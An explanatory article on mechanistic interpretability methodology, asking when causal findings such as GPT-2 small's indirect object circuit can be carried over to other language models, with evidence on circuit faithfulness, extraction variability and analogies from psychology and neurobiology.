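# Transporting causal findings from one studied language model to others

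## From an experiment on one model to a claim about others

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers change something inside a trained network and record how its behaviour changes. Most of their experiments on language models use a handful of networks that are small, freely downloadable or both. It is then easy to turn a finding about how one network from 2019 completes a certain kind of sentence into a claim about how language models in general do so.

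The source model is the one used in the experiment. A target model is one about which someone draws a conclusion without repeating the experiment. A transport claim is the claim that a causal finding from the source model is also true of the target model, either exactly or after some adjustment. The experiment itself cannot support extending the finding to the target model, because it involved only the source model.

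### The parts of a language model

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Venkatesh's *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) gives this example: "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to ..." A model that handles the sentence well assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

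Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: at a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, reads from them in proportion to those weights, and writes the result at the current position. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and transforms what has accumulated there. Neither part overwrites anything. Each adds its output to a running total:

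activity after a layer = activity before it + output of its attention heads + output of its feed-forward block

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive form makes transformers convenient to analyze, because the activity at any depth is the sum of what the parts have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

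The parameters are the numbers that determine what each head and block does. GPT-2 small, the model in the example below, has 124 million of them. Training starts from random values, set by the random seed, and adjusts them step by step to improve the model's predictions of its training text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the term model instance for one trained network with a particular architecture, starting parameters and set of training data. Changing only the seed therefore produces a different instance. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. Barez and colleagues warn that even within a single training run, an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

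### Features, circuits and interventions

The single numbers in a vector, often called neurons, make poor units of study because one neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars in an example from Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or subspaces of the model's internal activity that they take to stand for properties of the input. In the mango sentence, "this name has occurred before" would be a candidate. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that activity along the direction must influence the behaviour in question as well as accompany the property.

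A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. The components can be whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or features. The connections between them show which components pass information to which others.

To establish a circuit, researchers intervene on the model by changing its internal activity while it runs and seeing how the output changes. Observation alone is not enough, because a head may carry information that no later part of the model uses.

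Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Using zero as the neutral value can disrupt computations unrelated to the task, because later layers may depend on the component's usual level of output. Many researchers instead use the component's average activity over a set of other inputs.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) breaks it down into three runs. In the mango example, the clean run would use the original sentence, with the answer "Mary", and the corrupt run would end "Mary gave a mango to", with the answer "John". In the patched run, the researcher repeats the clean sentence but inserts one head's activity from the corrupt run. If the output shifts towards "John",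 the head was carrying information needed for the right answer. Patching from the clean run into the corrupt one instead measures how far that head alone can restore the original answer.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activity. A common method takes the average activity on texts that show a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average on texts that show the unwanted one, and adds a multiple of the difference as the model generates text. Researchers have used this method to make models refuse more or fewer requests. Successful steering is evidence that activity along the direction influences the behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model produces the behaviour without steering.

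### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences of the mango type. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. The team's main measure was the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. In a sentence at that average, the model makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

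The team traced the computation backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching restricted to chosen connections. This method separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "After Ann and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a mango to", where no name stands out as the answer.

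Replacing the activity of three heads in the late layers sharply cut the logit difference. At the final word, "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to into the output. Wang and colleagues named them name mover heads. They then looked for the heads that make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found four slightly earlier in the model. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to John. They depend on other heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A previous token head has already marked "went" as the word that follows "John", so at the second "John" the induction heads attend to "went".

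Together these heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which do not fit the simple procedure. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The team found the backup name mover heads by ablating all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, began to do so.

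To test the circuit as a whole, the team ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's activity with its average on the sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar and the positions of the names, but not which names they are or whether any repeats. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a share called its faithfulness. The test left the feed-forward blocks intact, and removing all of those after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part of the computation and depends on feed-forward blocks that it doesn't explain.

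### Why so many studies use the same models

Every step of that work required access to the parameters. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, distinguish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from closed ones, which accept and return text through a provider's interface. They conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic interpretability at all. Open-weight models sometimes can, though a study may also need the training data or code.

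The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, and they are far larger than GPT-2 small. Their developers can study their internals. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), academic groups study small open models and hope that the findings generalise. Even the outputs of closed models provide limited information. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, wanted to compare open and closed models by the probabilities they assign to their answers, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those don't give users these probabilities. Providers also update closed models, sometimes unannounced, and add hidden instructions and filters, so an outsider may not know exactly which target model a conclusion is about.

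Research on open models has concentrated on a few. GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, and because its indirect object circuit is already known, researchers can check new methods against it. Pythia, a family of open models, has public training data and many saved checkpoints. It is also one of the few families that let researchers study the effect of changing the random seed, and Trott was able to use nine seeds at each of four sizes. Convenient models attract research, which gives later researchers more reason to use them. In research on how language models represent grammar, *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that 30% of all results concern BERT and 62% concern four models. The review attributes the attention to BERT partly to its early availability.

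Some authors defend the habit by comparison with laboratory animals. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2 small to the white mice of biology and holds that experiments on it "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because its architecture is representative. This transport claim lacks most of the support it needs. Architecture is only one of the three things that make up a model instance, and even in architecture GPT-2 small differs from later models in size and often in design. Wang and colleagues also compare their work to the study of model organisms, but they claim only that phenomena found in one closely studied model are likely to turn up elsewhere. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, though not all of these heads attended to the two names.

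Rai and colleagues point out that if features and circuits recur across models, studies of small models can inform the study of large ones that nobody has examined. Otherwise, researchers would have to study each model and task separately, which would take much more effort.

### The argument in four premises

The full inference from one model to another has four premises. The source model is A, the target model is B and the mechanism is M.

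1. Source finding: in A, M has effect E on some behaviour.
2. Correspondence: B has the same mechanism, M.
3. Invariance: the differences between A and B do not change what M does, or change it in a known way.
4. Capability: the presence of M in B supports a claim about what B can do.

Not every conclusion needs all four premises. Predicting what ablating M would do in B requires only the premises up to and including invariance. Inferring an ability from a circuit also requires capability, as when someone argues from the indirect object circuit that a model can work out who receives what. Uncertainty also compounds across the premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

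Any one of them can fail while the others stand, and the indirect object circuit supplies a case of each.

Transport can also fail because the source finding is wrong. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, GPT-2 small, so that correspondence and invariance hold trivially. Path patching shows that the name mover heads act strongly on the output. A researcher who concluded that the model depends on them to name the recipient would be wrong about A, and therefore about B, because ablating all of them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. A high faithfulness score does not rule out such errors. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a mismatch between the circuit and the full model, and found some that left the two up to 3.09 apart on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56. What an intervention can establish about the model it was made on is a separate subject.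 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 published claims with the strength of the methods behind them.

Correspondence can fail even between models that behave alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that were trained with one recipe and differed from each other only in random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on indirect object identification. The team replaced the activity of chosen heads with their activity on a different sentence and checked whether the answer changed to match. They tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads to find the smallest subset that reliably changed the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five needed two. When the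 team required a 95% success rate, some of the five needed two heads and others three. Whether these differences amount to different mechanisms or to one mechanism laid out differently depends on what "same" means. But nobody could have inferred the number of heads from the accuracy scores, or used the heads' positions in one model to locate them in another, since, as Trott notes, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

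Chlenski and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and reasons in larger models, without examining the models' internals. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and deleted the text one sentence at a time to see which sentences each model relied on. For the median pair, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, while the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Some of the agreement in confidence came from both models getting the same questions right.

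Invariance fails when B has the mechanism but it does something different there because the components around it differ. This could happen with backup heads, which Wang and colleagues suspect GPT-2 small developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. If they are right, a target model with the same name movers and S-inhibition heads but trained without dropout may have no backups, and the ablation that reduced GPT-2 small's performance by 5% could wreck the target's. Induction heads are an actual case, though within one model. Earlier work had described them as heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next last time. In the mango sentence, the same kind of head supplies information about where "John" first appeared, which the S-inhibition heads then use, so a component's contribution depends partly on which components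 read from it.

Venkatesh measured how widely the effect of an ablation can vary between models. In three Qwen2.5 models, removing a single attention head did at least 80% of the possible damage to indirect object identification, and the two smaller models then preferred the wrong name. In three Pythia models, doing that much damage required removing two to five heads. The comparison is not a clean test of invariance, because the most important heads sit at very different depths in the two families and may not be the same mechanism. The families also differ in both training data and attention design. Still, the effect of removing one head in Pythia would have been a poor prediction of the effect in Qwen2.5.

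Even if B has the whole circuit and it works exactly as in GPT-2 small, B may not be capable of reliably telling who receives the mango. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, and this identifies the recipient only if the recipient's name occurs once. Wang and colleagues made both names repeat by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors.

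The measured size of the ability also depends on the scoring method. GPT-2 small nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but the right name's probability averages only 49% among all possible next tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scored the model on whether it produced the expected next token, put its accuracy at 79.7%. A target model with a perfect copy of the circuit would match the 49% and 79.7% figures only if everything else that competes for the next token were also the same.

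## What an intervention shows about the model it was made on

An argument that extends a finding from GPT-2 small to another model can be no stronger than the evidence for that finding. If two careful researchers can study the same network on the same task and report different circuits, it is unclear which circuit the other model should share. Researchers can test the original finding using only GPT-2 small.

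### Three kinds of question

An experiment's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to measure. One example is how far the average logit difference falls, over a given set of sentences, when a researcher replaces a head's activity with its average. The question "What does this head do?" is too vague to specify an estimand.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts estimands by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its running example is refusal, where a model turns down a harmful request.

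One question about association is whether activity at some layer predicts refusal. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. An accurate probe shows only that the activity contains information about refusal.

An intervention question is about whether changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, on average over a set of prompts. Researchers use ablation, activation patching and steering to answer questions of this kind.

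A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if someone tricked the model into answering a particular harmful prompt, would it have refused had this activity been different?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not establish a claim on a higher one. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, which medicine cannot test on an individual patient because no one can both take a drug and not take it. This is easier with a language model, since a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one attention head the second time. But the rerun does not show whether changing another head would have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues call this a problem of identification, meaning that the evidence is of the right kind but fits more than one answer.

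### How often the wording outruns the method

Their pilot study estimated how often published claims are worded at a higher rung than their methods can establish. The team picked 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, without formal sampling. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, copied out 186 claims and rated the rung of each claim's method and the rung of its wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

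One claim was purely conceptual and was excluded. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher rung than their method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically because authors described a patching result as "the circuit". It was two rungs for the other 23, as when authors report a probe's accuracy as what the model "encodes". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of such wording, 64%.

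These figures are uncertain because they depend partly on coding conventions. The codebook read wording literally, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even where it was only a name. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions lowers the rate to 47.0%. The codebook also conflicts with Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers, which classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

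Seven language models reclassified all 186 claims with the same codebook. Their agreement on the rung of each claim's wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which fell short of the 0.6 the team had set in advance. All seven agreed on only about a third of the claims. The share of claims found to have a gap ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large), and Claude Opus 4.5 itself found 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. The study supports the conclusion that overstatement is common, but not that it affects half of all claims. Joshi and colleagues stress that it also doesn't show the underlying findings are wrong.

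### Sufficient is not necessary

Activation patching can show that changing a set of components is enough to change the answer. Researchers often call this set the mechanism, which implies that the set is also necessary.

Suppose either of two heads can supply the name "Mary" on its own. Copying either head's clean activity into a corrupt run restores the answer, so each is sufficient. Ablating either one in a clean run doesn't change the answer, so neither is necessary. If the model instead needs both heads, ablating either one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction cannot tell these arrangements apart.

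In real networks, the remaining components may respond to the ablation, as GPT-2 small's backup name movers do. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trace the name for this compensation, the Hydra effect, to McGrath and colleagues (2023). They also describe a simpler kind of redundancy in Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning, without any ablation.

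An ablation measures the effect of losing a component after the rest of the network has adjusted, whereas path patching can isolate the component's direct effect. The claim "the name movers produce the answer" could refer to either effect, and a finding about one may hold in another model even if the finding about the other does not.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

Faithfulness tests a whole circuit at once. The general formula compares the circuit with two runs of the full model:

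faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupt score) / (clean score − corrupt score)

The clean and corrupt scores are the full model's results on ordinary and corrupt prompts. The circuit score is the result when only the circuit is intact. If the logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupt ones, and the circuit alone scores 3, its faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. If the corrupt prompts instead swap the two names, so that the full model scores −4 on them, faithfulness rises to 7/8, or 0.875, even though the circuit still scores 3. Faithfulness can also be negative. With a corrupt score of 0, a circuit that scores −1 because it gives the wrong name a higher logit has a faithfulness of −0.25. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small is this ratio with the corrupt score set to 0.

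A circuit's score depends on what the researcher does to everything outside the circuit. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They used it to extract circuits from six models for two tasks: indirect object identification and "greater-than", in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They scored each circuit twice, replacing the activity of everything outside it with activity from a corrupt prompt for the patching score and setting that activity to zero for the ablation score.

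| Model | Indirect object: patching | Indirect object: ablation | Greater-than: patching | Greater-than: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Taken alone, the patching scores suggest that the method works about equally well everywhere, but the ablation scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. On indirect objects, Phi-2 ranks first by ablation score and Gemma last, although Gemma's patching score is higher than Phi-2's. Neither score cleanly measures how well a small circuit explains the task. The circuits are not small (the one for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of 528 components, about 70%), which makes a high patching score easier to reach. The ablation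 scores may reflect the side effects of ablating with zeros.

The choice of intervention can reverse a conclusion. Seth and colleagues extracted a circuit for refusing harmful requests from the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests under patching, but its faithfulness under ablation was −2.61, and the cut-down model leaned towards complying with harmful requests.

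A researcher who keeps a circuit intact must also choose whether to keep only the connections in the circuit or every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in it. Makou and colleagues compared the two methods on five Pythia models. Keeping the extra connections raised the measured accuracy of the same core circuit by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

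### How far the circuit itself changes

All these scores take a circuit as given. Different prompts, or a different extraction method, can produce a different circuit from the same model.

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the prompts. Each prompt listed unrelated words, then repeated the first five, and the model had to produce the word that came next in the original list. The team drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, added a control condition that mixed the bands, and made three sets of prompts for each condition. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits. They extracted the circuits with ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal shifts the output by more than a threshold.

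The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuits from two sets of prompts in the same band had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion). Switching to another band lowered the overlap by only a further 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the variation came from redrawing the words in the prompts.

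The circuits nevertheless did the same job. On prompts from another draw of the same band, each model's circuits kept between 99% and 102% of their usual accuracy. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Makou and colleagues conclude that extraction picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure. The main result concerns only one very simple task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement.

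The size of the parts also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and indirect object identification, in five models of roughly two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the largest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

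When circuits were built from attention heads and feed-forward blocks, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 3.9% when they were built from individual neurons. The coarser circuits were consistent across prompts but barely specific to the task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Finding that another model shares such a circuit would be weak evidence about how either model adds numbers.

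Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. In the one model they tested, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. The features can also differ from one training run to the next.

Both extraction methods estimate the effect of patching every part at once instead of patching each in turn. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

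Seth and colleagues found an equally sharp disagreement between methods in GPT-2 small. Three related methods recovered 60% to 67% of 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit. A fourth recovered none of them, yet its circuit scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under ablation. Twelve of its top 15 components were feed-forward blocks, the part of the computation that the original circuit left unexplained. The two circuits may therefore each describe part of one process, and a researcher would have to choose which one to look for in a second model.

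Two finished circuits can also appear to match because of how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each overlapped by 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. An apparent match between a source and a target model can therefore come from a sorting rule. The result doesn't measure how unstable a circuit is within one network, because the comparison is between two.

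Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many of these choices together when studying how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects. Crossing the options for extraction method, ablation, corrupt prompts, metric and other settings gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale reduced each circuit to a short statement of its main location in the model and its size. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Fixing the metric lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing the type of ablation lowered it only to 70.1% and fixing the prompt template only to 72.3%.

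Much of this disagreement is about size. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about location, versus 38.2% for random circuits. So the extracted circuits contain some information about the model, but not enough to determine which layers perform the computation.

Mahale argues that the circuits are not versions of one mechanism, because two circuits tended to get different sentences right. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a third of the circuits had only ten of a possible 32,491 connections, and accuracy at some sizes was as low as 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Circuits that barely perform the task cannot show whether those that perform it well share a mechanism. By contrast, Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to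 93% of examples in all but the smallest model. This is also weak evidence, since two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 82%. Their argument therefore depends on the connections that helped every band alike.

### Whether success on a task is enough

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) would judge interpretability by results on a proxy task, chosen so that success on it would advance some larger goal. On this view, if adding a direction to a model's activity reliably makes the model refuse harmful requests, it matters little whether the direction is the model's own variable for refusal.

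Relying on a test result is reasonable as long as the use stays close to the test. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and steering directions that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

CircuitKIT reports a case in which a good faithfulness score was a poor guide to pruning. Seth and colleagues ranked the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in ten ways, removed the lowest-ranked 30% under each ranking, and measured how much accuracy the model kept on yes-or-no reading questions. Rankings with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). Faithfulness therefore can't replace a direct test of the pruned model. But the correlation comes from one model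 and one task, and its direction changed on other tasks, so it doesn't show that faithful circuits are bad for pruning.

The pragmatist's best answer is to run the proxy task on the target model, which makes a transport claim unnecessary. But transport matters most when researchers can't run that test. They then need some reason to expect the source model's result to recur in the target, and past success on the source model alone doesn't provide one.

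### What a finding must state

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the alternatives they have not ruled out, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. Sheng and Fu add the extraction rule, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline. To transport a finding, researchers must state at least its quantity, intervention, prompts and metric. If they omit the intervention, for example, "a faithful indirect object circuit in Gemma-2-2B" could mean a score of 1.00 or 0.24.

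In the best-known result about GPT-2 small, ablating every attention head outside the indirect object circuit, using averages from three-name sentences, leaves 87% of the average logit difference on generated two-name sentences. This is a narrower claim than "the model has an indirect object circuit". Another researcher could try to reproduce that number in a second model. Selection diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark where two settings may differ, also require this kind of quantity as a starting point.

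## Claims about one model and claims about a population of models

A researcher who has measured something precisely in GPT-2 small may want to know only about that model. More often, the researcher is using it as a sample of one from a larger population of models. A claim about the population needs different evidence from a claim about the one model, but the same sentence in a paper can express either.

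In 1894, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband coined the terms "idiographic" for research that describes a particular case and "nomothetic" for research that looks for general laws. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues explain in *Beyond Nomothetics and Idiographics* that psychologists later used "nomothetic" both for laws that hold for every person and for statistics that describe a population as a whole, although either can hold without the other. Trott considers mechanistic interpretability arguably nomothetic because researchers hope to find mechanisms that other models share, even though they experiment on single model instances.

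### What would confirm or refute each claim

Phan and colleagues point out that "People have the need to believe in a just world" could be about all people, most people, some people, a particular group or the average person. "Language models have induction heads" is just as ambiguous. It could mean any of the last three claims below, where M is a mechanism and K is a kind of model, but authors often write it when their evidence is for the first.

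| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This model has M | Experiments on this model | Experiments on this model |
| Some models of kind K have M | One instance with M | A check of every instance, or a proof that K rules M out |
| Most models of kind K have M | A large majority with M in a representative sample | A small minority with M in such a sample |
| All models of kind K have M | A check of every instance, or a proof that K guarantees M | One instance without M |

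Even for a single model, a failed search is weak evidence that M is absent. One of the extraction methods in CircuitKIT recovered none of the heads it should have found in GPT-2 small.

"Some" claims are the easiest to confirm, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that research on language models usually tests claims of this kind. For example, Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that at least one language model uses name mover heads to complete the mango sentence. Experiments can rarely refute a "some" claim, because K usually includes models that nobody has trained. The same paper therefore suggests that claims about what no model can do require reasoning more than experiments.

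Reasoning can also establish some claims about all models in a population. No attention head in GPT-2 reads from later tokens, whatever the seed or training data, because the architecture prevents it. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that training will produce name mover heads.

Phan and colleagues say that researchers who find an exception to an "all" claim must either reconsider the law or restate the conditions under which it holds. Suppose someone had concluded from GPT-2 small that changing the answer takes three heads in all models with its architecture. The five models that He and colleagues retrained each needed two, which refutes this. The researcher could limit the claim to models trained with OpenAI's original recipe, but would then have evidence from only one model. Narrowing the claim is useful only if the new version predicts something about models nobody has examined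 yet.

### Averages that describe no member

A claim about the average model may be true of no actual model. The psychologist Peter Molenaar made a version of this point about people in 2004, using the concept of ergodicity from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person many times. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) lists two conditions for this, stationarity (the statistics don't change over time) and homogeneity (they are the same for every person). Molenaar argued that psychological processes almost never meet both, so results about populations generally don't carry over to individuals.

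Hamaker and Schuurman describe a researcher who studies alcohol and anxiety. In his diary study, each person is less anxious after a drink. In a survey taken on a single evening, people who have drunk more are more anxious. Both results are correct, because people differ in how anxious they usually are and how much they usually drink, and the survey reflects those differences.

Real data also show gaps between patterns across people and patterns within one person. Lundh (2023) describes an example in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*. When psychologists compare many people, they find five personality factors, known as the Big Five. But when Molenaar and Campbell analysed repeated questionnaires from single individuals for *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, they found two, three or four factors, depending on the person.

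The nearest equivalent of repeated measurements on one person is running one model on many prompts. A finished model's parameters no longer change, so a fixed set of prompts easily satisfies stationarity. Homogeneity is doubtful. Even if models with stronger induction heads score better on some task, strengthening those heads in one model may not raise its score, because larger models may have both stronger heads and better scores. Averaging the results of interventions across models doesn't remove the problem. If ablating M lowers accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points across ten models, every model may lose 40 points, or five may lose 80 and the others none.

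### Different settings, same rhythm

Biologists have studied this problem in nerve circuits. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that no two brains are the same. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a lobster circuit that produces a repeating pattern of bursts called the pyloric rhythm. Their simplified version had three cells and seven connections. They used five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each connection, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

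Of these circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) produced a rhythm within the range recorded from 99 real lobsters on all 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. The successful circuits included every combination of cell versions. Six of the seven connections took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh was above 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that went up to 100, in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. A scientist who measured one successful circuit and generalised all its settings would have been wrong about most of them and probably right about one, and could not have told from that circuit which one.

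These were simulations, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether they are good evidence about how much real circuits vary. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports later measurements in which a given property varied two- to sixfold between animals. So real circuits do vary, but sixfold is far less than the range of the simulated connections.

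Marder also describes a study that picked out 164 simulated nerve cells that each fired a single spike per burst. When the team built a new cell from the average of those cells' settings, it fired three spikes per burst. Averaging the parameters of several language models that do the same task could likewise produce a model unlike any of them.

Differences between individuals can also appear only when conditions change. In Marder's crabs, the rhythm looked normal in every animal at ordinary temperatures, but in hot water it broke down differently in each one. Models that give the same answers on ordinary prompts may likewise give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

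### Training runs that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such splits by training many models that differed only in random seed. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The team then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different answers, so a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that always follows the other scores 0%.

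With one mixture of training sentences, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also have been 70%, but none would have behaved like a typical three-layer model.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in models trained to add. They trained models with 200 seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group.

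They also made 80 copies of a larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and gave each new random values in its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained the copies further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher. Because the copies shared most of their starting parameters, these results probably understate how much fully separate runs can differ.

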